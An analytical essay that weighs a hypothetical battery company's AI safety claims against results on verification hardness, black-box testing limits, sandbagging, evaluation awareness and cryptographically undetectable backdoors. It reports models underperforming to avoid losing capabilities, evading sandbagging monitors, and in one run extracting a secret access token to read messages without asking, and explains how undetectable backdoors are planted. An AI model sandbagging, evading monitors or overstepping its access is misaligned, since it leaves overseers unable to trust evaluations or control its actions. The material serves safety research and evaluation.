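Nobody can try 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, so a useful verifier has to use methods that don't test each one. In practice, verification is limited by how much computation those methods need.

Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. Once you know which ReLUs are active (passing on a positive number), the calculation is linear, and standard methods can quickly find its highest and lowest values. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units.

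Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Anyone who is given an input that violates the property can check it quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved, no algorithm gives the right answer for every network in polynomial time. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

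A network can encode a logical puzzle, which is why the general problem is so hard. Let x, y and z each be 1 for true or 0 for false. The condition "x or y or not z" is then

c = 1 − max(0, z − x − y),

which is 0 when x and y are false and z is true, and 1 otherwise. Given m conditions of this kind, c₁ to cₘ, one more ReLU combines them:

max(0, c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)).

The network outputs 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. A verifier that could always quickly tell whether such a network ever outputs 1 could also quickly solve every puzzle of this form. Programmers can translate a wide range of scheduling and design problems into such puzzles.

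Hardness, like undecidability, is a property of a whole class of problems. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates it with chess on the usual 8 × 8 board, but the theorem cited there is about N × N boards as N grows. Similarly, a particular network may be easy to verify even though the general problem is hard. Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) activation patterns. Their program still proved several properties, including that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units.

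Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools, each running on a single rented machine with at most six hours for each set of problems. One set uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights in its standard form. Another uses a vision transformer, which has the same basic architecture as a language model.

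A typical competition problem is to prove that no sufficiently small change to a given picture will change the network's answer. Verifiers can therefore work on networks with more than 100 million weights, but mostly only for inputs very close to a given one. The battery company's claim covers every input, and a large language model can have a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16.

Because the problem is NP-hard, a reviewer has good reason to ask how the checking program obtained the company's certificate, though the hardness doesn't show that the certificate is wrong. If the program proved the claim for the whole model and every input, it went far beyond the tasks set for the best tools in the competition. It may instead have checked a simplified copy of the model or a short list of inputs.

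The checking program could also contain mistakes. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer, so incompleteness hurts a team's score much less than unsoundness. However, the organisers don't generally know the right answers in advance. If the tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an input.

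Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. A network that only just satisfies a property in exact arithmetic might violate it when run on the company's servers. Both problems could be undermining defeaters for the certificate and deserve more of a reviewer's time than Rice's theorem.

### Sound, complete and fast: a trilemma

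Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines several of these limits into a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time) all at once. Two theorems are meant to support this. The first, which relies on NP-hardness, is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable, assuming P ≠ NP. The second is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because it has time to try only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal presents the second as independent of the first and says it would hold even if P = NP.

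A simple classifier illustrates the second theorem. It has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Given a number x between 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05.

Suppose a verifier tests a classifier on the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but both output 1 on all nine inputs. A sound verifier must reject the second, so it must also reject the first, which makes it incomplete.

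But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. Such a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and extremely fast. The proof of the second theorem tacitly restricts the verifier to trying inputs and looking at outputs.

Even with that restriction, one trial at x = 0.05 settles every case except θ = 0.05 itself, because the classifier outputs 1 at that point exactly when θ is less than 0.05. Agarwal proves that n trials can leave a verifier wrongly rejecting aligned classifiers across an interval of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but sets the pass mark after the verifier has chosen its trials. In a real safety case, the verifier would know the pass mark before choosing them.

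The second theorem holds for black-box verifiers, which see only outputs. Another reason its proof can't work for white-box verifiers, which also see the weights, is that a short argument about untested inputs would then resolve whether P = NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If P = NP, some fast algorithm would correctly determine whether any ReLU network violates a simple property, so it would be sound, complete and tractable. Proving that no white-box verifier can be all three, without assuming P ≠ NP, would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

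The trilemma still holds, because the first theorem is enough to prove it. If a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable, no verifier can be all three. But for white-box verification of ordinary finite networks, the only support for the trilemma is NP-hardness.

Agarwal also ran a small experiment on a network with two inputs, 32 ReLUs and one output. Training aimed to keep the output at 0.5 or more whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit could take from the ranges of the units before it.

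This method is sound but often too pessimistic, because it ignores connections between units. Take

max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.7

for x between 0 and 1. The output is always 0.7. But each ReLU can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the method guarantees only that the output is at least 0 − 1 + 0.7 = −0.3. If the verifier splits the range of x into ten equal parts and checks each one separately, the guarantee rises to 0.6. Splitting is an effective remedy, but ten parts for each of d inputs makes 10ᵈ boxes to check.

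In the experiment, the verifier certified squares covering up to 49% of the region where the network was meant to be safe. It could not certify the square covering 64%, and for the whole region it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal takes this to confirm the trilemma and attributes the gap to the second theorem.

The experiment is weak evidence for that. Interval bound propagation works from the network's weights, so a limit on trying inputs can't explain why it failed. The network also had only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, and Agarwal reports no complete check, so the verifier may sometimes have been correct not to issue a certificate.

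A complete check would have been easy. With two inputs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane. Thirty-two lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 32 + (32 × 31)/2 = 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and a laptop could check every corner in a moment.

Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which of the three properties they are giving up and which inputs the guarantee covers. This is good advice, but the paper's definition of completeness conflates certifying every safe system with covering every input. A verifier that rejects some safe systems can still certify others for every input, and such a certificate would support the battery company's claim. A certificate that covers only half the inputs would not support it, because the company promised safety "whatever input it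 receives".

The theorems therefore affect different claims about the company's checking program in different ways.

| Claim or argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program gives the right answer about every possible AI agent, with no limit on memory or steps | Defeats | Rice's theorem rules out exactly this |
| The program gives the right answer about every ReLU network in polynomial time | Defeats, if P ≠ NP | Verifying these networks is NP-hard |
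| The program is fast and sound, and it refused to certify a competitor's model, so that model is unsafe | Defeats, if P ≠ NP | A fast, sound verifier must reject some safe networks, so this inference is undercut |
| The program certified today's model, so next year's retrained model will be safe too | Narrows | The conclusion holds only for versions that the company checks again, or for parts that retraining can't change |
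| The program soundly certified this model for every input, so this model is safe in the way the certificate describes | Does not reach | The company needs one correct certificate, not a complete verifier |

### Building a system that comes with a proof

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should design AI systems to be provable from the start, instead of training a model and then trying to verify it. Developers would begin with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. In the simplest design, a judge program checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system meets the judge's standard whatever the model outputs, as long as the model always halts.

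The battery company could apply this idea by placing a small gateway program between the assistant and everything else. The gateway offers no command for deleting or overwriting restricted files. It also labels every working session as either clean or restricted, and enforces four rules:

- Every session starts clean, with an empty memory.
- A session that reads a restricted file becomes restricted and stays that way.
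- Any file that a restricted session writes becomes a restricted file.
- Only clean sessions can send anything outside the company, and they can send only their own data or unrestricted files.

The company can now prove that clean sessions and unrestricted files never contain restricted data. This is true at the start. Reading an unrestricted file brings no restricted data into a session, and reading a restricted file marks the session as restricted. Restricted sessions can write only to restricted files. Since no single command can make the statement false, it stays true after any sequence of commands. Only clean sessions can send data out, so restricted data never leaves through the gateway.

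The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, how large it is or what code it writes. It holds even if the assistant runs the programs constructed in the proof of Rice's theorem. But it does depend on the session starting clean, and the company trained the model further after buying it. If the training material included restricted documents, the model may have memorised parts of them and could leak them even in a clean session. The company would then have to train the model without those documents or treat every session as restricted.

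The gateway would sometimes block harmless requests. Suppose a scientist asks the assistant to compare restricted test results with published research. Once the assistant has opened the results, it can't search an outside website, even if the search reveals nothing, so the scientist would have to download the papers first. Melo and colleagues acknowledge similar drawbacks in their judge, which takes extra time to run and may make the system less accurate when it substitutes default outputs.

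Proof-carrying code could allow more. Under this approach, the assistant may take an action only if it supplies a proof that the action is safe, which a simple program then checks. It could send its search request after opening the results if it proved that the request didn't depend on them. The drawback, according to Gumbau Mezquita, is that the system cannot take a safe action if the proof is too complicated for the checker to accept. If the company also requires a new proof after every change to the system, the assistant has to stop working until the check is finished.

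The guarantee also covers only the routes the gateway controls. Fox's concern about leaks during computation applies here, because a restricted session might signal to a clean one by keeping a shared processor busy in a particular pattern. The company could run restricted sessions on separate hardware, or accept this as a residual doubt if it can show the risk is negligible.

Some other kinds of harm are much harder to specify. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty with their design is defining the judge. A gateway can recognise an attempt to send a restricted file, but it can't recognise every dangerously wrong answer about when a battery cell will overheat. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is bound to be incomplete, and proposes physically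 enforced limits that do not depend on the state of the software. In the company's laboratory, such a limit could be a thermal switch that disconnects an overheating cell whatever the assistant has advised.

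## Claims that testing has shown the system safe or incapable

The battery company claims that the assistant will do nothing seriously harmful in use, because it did nothing harmful in 20,000 trial tasks, and that it lacks the skill to mount a serious cyberattack, because it failed the hacking exercises. Both claims rely on an inference from the assistant's behaviour in tests to its behaviour elsewhere. Rice's theorem has no bearing on them, because neither relies on a program that can verify every AI system. However, two papers from 2026 set limits on the inference from tests.

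### What clean tests show about real use

Suppose the assistant does something harmful on a fraction ε of the kind of tasks the company tried. The chance of seeing no harm in 20,000 independent trials is (1 − ε)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when ε is about 1 in 6,700. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. But if 300 scientists each make 20 requests a day for 250 working days a year, they will make 1.5 million requests, and a rate of 1 in 6,700 would result in more than 200 harmful actions. The clean record is therefore not enough to show that the assistant is safe, even if real requests are exactly like the trial tasks.

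They may also be different. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that behave badly only on certain inputs, which are rare in tests and common in use. For example, a self-driving car's test data may include very little snow, but an owner in a snowy region could meet it on nearly every trip. Srivastava calls such inputs triggers, whether or not anybody planted them. Three numbers describe the problem:

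- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that a real input is a trigger.
- L is how much more harm the model does on a trigger than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Srivastava then compares a model that never does harm with one that behaves identically except on triggers, so the second model's average harm in real use is δL. A tester runs one of the two on m random test inputs and estimates its average harm in real use.

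1. Each test misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss them with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. When all the tests miss, the two models give the same outputs, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both.
3. The correct answers are 0 and δL. An estimate below the midpoint, δL/2, is wrong by more than δL/2 for the harmful model. Any other estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for the harmless one.
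4. If a coin toss decided which model the tester received, the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint half the time. The average error is then at least half of δL/2, or δL/4.
5. Counting only the cases where all the tests miss, the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is an average over the two models, so the error must be at least this large for one of them, however the tester calculates the estimate.

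Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs and one in ten real inputs (δ = 0.1), L = 1, and the tester runs 100,000 tests. (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. That is a large error when the correct answer is either 0 or 0.1. A tighter argument doubles this bound, because the errors for the two models in step 4 always add up to at least δL and so average at least δL/2.

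On average, it takes a million tests to hit the first trigger. A 95% chance of hitting at least one requires ln(20)/ε tests, or about three million. The battery company's 20,000 tests would have had a 2% chance of hitting one.

The calculation assumes that the harmful model is indistinguishable from the harmless one on every input that isn't a trigger. Real failures often show up on similar inputs too. For example, a car that can't handle snow will probably also slide in heavy rain. Srivastava adds that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

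### Choosing the tests or looking inside the model

Good testers don't just draw inputs at random. They follow up on anything suspicious, and Srivastava gives a separate bound for these adaptive testers. Suppose a lottery makes each possible input a trigger with probability ε. The answers to earlier tests then give no clue about where the triggers are, so every new test hits one with probability ε, however cleverly the tester chooses it. The chance of hitting any trigger in m tests is at most mε, and the comparison between two models gives an expected error of at least

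(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this is about 0.0000002, roughly 100,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. Srivastava explains that the lottery applies to real inputs too, so on average they are also triggers with probability ε. The adaptive bound therefore doesn't show that a determined tester would miss behaviour that is common in real use. To prove that, Srivastava needs a cryptographic trigger, which only someone with a secret key can produce. (The adaptive bound also needs real inputs to be too varied for the tester to try more than a small share of them.)

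Another option is to look inside the model with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the current input is a trigger. The probe's quality, γ, is the fraction of triggers it flags, plus the fraction of other inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. Srivastava says that the following number of samples is enough to estimate average harm to within e, with a probability of failure of at most η:

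(18 / γ²e²) × ln(12/η).

If the probe is right 90% of the time on both samples of real use and test inputs, γ is 0.8. The tester then needs about 1.5 million of each to estimate average harm to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

The correction for the probe's errors in Srivastava's proof is wrong because it doesn't account for how common triggers are. Suppose triggers make up 10% of inputs, each causes 1 unit of harm, and other inputs cause none. Half of the inputs this probe flags are then false alarms. The proposed method estimates the average harm at about 0.012 instead of the true 0.1, however many samples the tester collects.

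The stated number of samples is still enough without a probe if the company can see how much harm each real use did, because it can take the average. A standard formula, ln(2/η)/(2e²), gives about 18,000 real uses for the same accuracy. So the samples of real use get the tester past the limit on random testing, and the company doesn't have those before launch. A probe helps more when harm is slow to appear, as when a wrong answer about a battery cell causes a fire months later.

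### Failing a test on purpose

The promise about hacking skill is an inability claim, like the ones in DeepMind's case. A model that solves a hacking exercise has shown that it has the skill, but one that fails may lack the skill, may have needed a better prompt, or may have failed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks what an evaluator can conclude from such a failure. Mahran describes every agent, whether a model or an evaluator, by the inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that look the same to an agent form a cell, and the agent's cells make up its partition.

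The argument requires one axiom, that an agent gives the same output for all inputs in the same cell, meaning inputs it can't tell apart. The agent therefore can't carry memories from one test to the next, and any random number it uses to choose a reply counts as part of the input.

Mahran's worked example has twenty solved exercises, one for each combination of a final answer from 0 to 9 and valid or flawed reasoning. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the exercises into ten cells of two. It shows the examinee an exercise, and the examinee passes by returning any exercise with the same final answer.

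| Examinee | What it can tell apart | What it hands back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Answers and reasoning | The valid exercise with the same answer | Passes all 20 |
| Equal | Answers only | The valid exercise with the same answer | Passes all 20 |
| Blurred | Answers only, but 8 looks like 3 | The same exercise for 3 and for 8 | Fails on the 3s or the 8s |

The sharp examinee can behave exactly like the equal examinee by working out what the evaluator sees and ignoring everything else. More generally, any examinee that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can pretend to be no sharper than the evaluator. The blurred examinee can't pretend to be sharper than it is, because it can't reply differently to a 3 and an 8.

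Suppose a second evaluator, who reads only the reasoning, joins the first. Together they can tell all twenty exercises apart. If the sharp examinee keeps handing back valid exercises, it now fails on all ten flawed ones, but so does the equal examinee. The evaluators still can't distinguish concealment from weakness, even though they can see everything in the replies.

The same thing can happen with any weaker agent that the examinee imitates. If the examinee can tell apart everything that the weaker agent can, some rule for choosing replies would copy the weaker agent exactly. An evaluator that sees only behaviour could not then distinguish the examinee from the weaker agent. Mahran concludes that if a safety case relies on behaviour alone to argue that a model lacks an ability, it must assume the model's cooperation, meaning that the model isn't hiding what it can do.

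This conclusion barely depends on partitions, since two systems that always behave identically look identical to any observer. The more distinctive half of the theory, about catching examinees that distinguish fewer prompts than the evaluator does, has limited use for language models. A model that can repeat its prompt exactly counts as distinguishing all prompts, so it never falls short of its evaluator. Mahran accepts this and notes that the theorem shows only that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists. The model may be unable to compute that rule, may lack information about how the weaker agent behaves, or may have no tendency to deceive.

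### Applying the test

Step 2 of the test restates each result as something that no method can achieve:

- Srivastava: no method that sees only a model's outputs on m random test inputs can estimate the average harm in real use with an expected error below (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for both models, assuming that they differ only on triggers.
- Mahran: no method that sees only behaviour can distinguish a model that lacks an ability from a model that has it and copies the first one exactly, assuming the axiom.

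Unlike undecidability theorems, Srivastava's and Mahran's results undercut the company's inference even though the company never claimed to have a universal verifier. Srivastava and Mahran each describe two systems that could have produced the test record the company is relying on. To infer that its assistant is safe or incapable, the company has to rule out one of the two, and it can't do that from the record. Matiyasevich's theorem, by contrast, shows that every algorithm fails on some equation, which doesn't affect the proof about the number 31.

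| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant did no harm in 20,000 trial tasks, so its rate of harm on tasks from the same source is probably below 1 in 6,700 | Does not reach | A random sample supports claims about its own source |
| It did no harm in the trial tasks, so it will do no serious harm in use | Defeats | A model that does harm in one real use in ten could easily have the same record |
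| It did no harm in the trial tasks, and real tasks are very similar, so harm in use will be rare | Narrows | The conclusion holds only as far as the company can show the similarity |
| It failed the hacking exercises, so it lacks the skill | Defeats | A skilled model imitating a weaker one would also fail |
| It still failed after experts trained it on worked examples, so it lacks the skill | Leaves a residual doubt | Some concealment might survive the training |
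| It solved a hacking exercise, so it has at least that much skill | Does not reach | Neither result casts doubt on a success |

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts safety claims by how a difference between tests and real use would affect them. A claim that a model can do something still holds. So does an upper limit on bad behaviour, provided the tests provoke more of it than real use does. The most vulnerable claims set a limit on behaviour that the model could suppress when it recognises a test. For example, a safety case might require a scheming rate below 10% in deployment. If the model schemes in 5% of tests, but the rate is 20 percentage points higher in deployment, the actual rate is 25% and the model doesn't meet the requirement, although it seemed to in tests.

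If an argument is meant only to make its conclusion credible, how much the theorems weaken it depends on how likely real models are to behave like the ones in the theorems.

### Do models recognise tests and underperform?

A model has to be able to recognise tests to behave well just because it is being tested. Mahran's axiom supports the company's case. If the assistant can't tell a hacking exercise from a real opportunity to attack, it must do the same thing in both, so if it fails the exercise, it would also fail at a real attack.

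However, current models are quite good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

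Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. They also point out that this assumes the model answers honestly. That assumption is a problem for an inability argument, because a model that conceals its hacking skill could also conceal its ability to recognise tests.

Models often notice that they are being tested, even when no one asks them about it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial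 evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues report an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and inserting such thoughts reduced it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Frequent recognition is therefore a reason to trust test results less, but it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

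There is less evidence of models underperforming on their own initiative. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities, and that goals in its instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour. More recently, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging.

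How reassuring that is depends on whether the monitoring would have caught underperformance. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could evade monitors designed specifically to detect it. Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Models can also be bad at underperforming convincingly. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a model must know what the test measures and how the weaker model would answer. Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests but was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of samples. Exact concealment is therefore a strong assumption for current models, though a company can't rely on its model making such mistakes.

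### Making tests resemble real use

The simplest reply to Srivastava is to test on realistic inputs, and the paper includes a formula for how much this helps. The mismatch between test inputs and real ones adds at most τL to the error in estimating harm, where τ is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any set of inputs.

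In the worked example, triggers have probability 0.000001 in tests and 0.1 in use, so τ is at least 0.099999. A company could therefore rule the example out by showing that τ was below 0.01. But it is difficult to show that two sources of text are nearly identical, because someone may always find a difference that the company missed. In the EvalDetectBench experiment, for instance, a score of 0.89 is only possible if τ is at least about 0.53 for those transcripts.

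Developers have made tests more like real use by reusing real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, and had Astra continue each one from the same point in a simulated workspace. When another model had to pick the real transcript out of a pair, it wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mixture of models in the original traffic.

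In the simulation, OpenAI's monitor also flagged 34 of Astra's runs for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for the previous model. In one of Astra's runs, it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages without asking the user.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, simulated research work inside an AI company, and the models they tested could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real deployment. The battery company could build such simulations from its scientists' past requests. These would support a claim about how the system handles similar requests, but not about how it would act in an emergency that the laboratory has never had.

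### Bringing out hidden ability

Mahran's result covers a fixed model, so evaluators can avoid this limit by changing the model. Mahran discusses several experiments of this kind. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. Hofstätter and colleagues found that better prompts were enough to restore hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but for one model, only further training restored them on a programming task.

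Another method is to add random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but if the model is underperforming on purpose, a little noise may disrupt the cause before it damages the skill, and so raise the score. Tice and colleagues told models to underperform and then added noise. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

These methods make an inability argument much stronger. If the battery company's assistant still can't hack after security experts have trained it on good demonstrations, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't know how. Some doubt remains because researchers had mostly trained or instructed the models in these experiments to underperform, and concealment that a model developed on its own might be harder to remove.

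Suspiciously low scores are a less useful sign of deliberate underperformance. A person who knows none of the answers to a two-choice quiz should get about half of them right, so a score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this idea on small language models and found that models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. Mahran warns more generally that a detector of this sort will miss any model that imitates honest weakness well enough, and may flag some models that are actually weak. Tests of such a detector should therefore include models that are actually weak.

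### Probes and monitoring in use

Both results, as stated, cover only evaluators that see behaviour, so they don't apply to evaluators that read a model's internal activity. Reading internal activity helps most when a probe finds something, because a probe can respond differently to two inputs only if the model's internal activity differs between them. If the probe responds identically, either the model treats the inputs alike or the probe has missed the difference. A probe's failure to find signs of hacking skill is therefore only as convincing as the evidence that it would have detected them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues showing that probes have trouble generalising from one kind of deception to another.

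Monitoring real use addresses Srivastava's problem most directly, because every sample comes from deployment. If one real input in ten is a trigger, 29 uses give a 95% chance of encountering one, compared with three million random tests in the worked example. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, inside the company and for customers.

But a single incident can cause serious harm, so discovering the problem only when one happens is too late. The battery company could start with tasks whose results it can check or reverse, as aircraft manufacturers start with a small fleet, or have the monitor block dangerous actions before they happen. A gradual start would reveal frequent failures quickly, but would do little about a failure that occurs once in a million real uses.

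A monitor also shouldn't depend entirely on what the model writes. In an experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel, a monitor read the answers and written reasoning of models that had been told to underperform. It missed 2–6% of successful attempts to underperform when the models didn't know about the monitor, and 16–36% when they did. Mahran proves that a model controlling one source of information can hide only what no other source reveals, provided the evaluator checks the sources against each other and the model can't affect the other sources. For the battery company, that means comparing the assistant's account of its work with a server log of the commands it ran, kept on a machine where the assistant can't edit it.

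## Claims that no backdoor is present: what the cryptographic theorems prove

The battery company claims that its assistant has no backdoor because a scan of the weights found nothing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that passes every practical scan of the weights, including scans nobody has invented yet.

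"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tries the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm can then sell approvals to applicants.

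A backdoor in this sense consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key for it. The second uses the key to change almost any input very slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer.

### What "undetectable" means

A detector is any program that examines a model and outputs "clean" or "backdoored". Its advantage is the difference between the probability that it outputs "clean" for an honestly trained model and the probability that it does so for a backdoored one. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0.

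Honest and backdoored models are *computationally indistinguishable* if every detector that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. The advantage depends on n, roughly the length of the secret key, and is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible.

This makes a clean scan almost worthless as evidence, because a backdoored model is practically as likely to pass it as an honest one.

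The quantifiers are also less favourable to the company than those in Rice's theorem, which allows different verifiers to fail on different programs. Undetectability means that a single way of planting backdoors gets past every efficient detector, so the supplier doesn't need to know which scan the company will use.

### When the detector sees only outputs

The theorem that covers every kind of model relies on digital signatures. A phone maker, for example, signs each software update with a secret key, and every phone checks the signature with a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature, but no efficient program can produce a new valid one without the secret key, except with negligible probability. This holds even if the program is given valid signatures on other messages of its choice.

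Assuming that one-way functions exist, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box detector can recognise. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers as the original model would. The proof is a reduction, which turns any successful detector into a way of breaking the signatures:

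1. Suppose an efficient detector that only submits inputs and reads outputs has advantage a.
2. The honest and backdoored models agree on every input without a valid signature. The detector can therefore treat them differently only if it submits a valid signature.
3. It must do so with probability at least a.
4. A forger could run the detector on the backdoored model, which requires only the public key, and check each submitted input for a valid signature. The forger would succeed with probability at least a.
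5. Forgery has negligible probability, so a is negligible.

In Srivastava's example of rare triggers, a few million random tests would probably have found one. More testing doesn't help here, because finding a trigger requires forging a signature. The backdoored model also has to be about as accurate as the original, since otherwise an accuracy test would detect the backdoor.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But most cryptography depends on the same assumption, so a company that relies on digital signatures for its software updates can't easily reject it here.

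This theorem does not cover the battery company's scan, which reads the weights. Someone who examined the network might notice that part of it checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues think some versions could be hard to spot, but they did not prove it. They proved that reading the weights would not help an efficient program find an input on which the two models differ.

The company trained its model further after buying it, but this may not have removed a backdoor. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's answers on the training examples. Ordinary examples contain no valid signature, so the signature check gives the same result on all of them and its weights tend to stay as they are. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rebuild a network so that further training changes nothing. The company would notice this, because its own training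 would have had no effect.

### When the detector sees the weights

For white-box detectors, Goldwasser and colleagues have theorems about two particular kinds of network. Each has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never trained. In the first kind, which uses a method called random Fourier features, the hidden layer turns an input x into m numbers:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a list of random weights drawn from a bell curve, bᵢ is a random shift, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training chooses only the output weights w₁ to wₘ. The network answers "yes" if w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) is positive and "no" if it is negative.

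Now suppose that for some secret list s, every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding s to the input shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, all m numbers change sign, and so does their weighted sum. The network gives the opposite answer. (This requires that the sum was not extremely close to zero to begin with.)

Random weights with this hidden pattern are hard to tell from ordinary random weights. This hardness rests on an assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two standard lattice problems are estimating the shortest distance between grid points and finding a set of short steps that point in independent directions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, solves both problems for every lattice. This worst-case assumption requires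 only that some lattices be hard.

An efficient detector for the backdoored networks would also give an efficient test for whether a set of weights contains the pattern. The tester would train an output layer on top of the weights in the usual way, then run the detector on the finished network. Because of that link, an efficient test for the pattern would solve the lattice problems.

The second kind of network uses ReLUs instead of cosines. Its theorem assumes that the planted clique problem is hard on average. In that problem, you are given a large random network of acquaintances and have to tell whether someone has added a group of people who all know each other.

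In these theorems, the detector can see the training data as well as the weights. But the theorems don't describe modern language models, which have many layers, nearly all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if training also changed the hidden layer.

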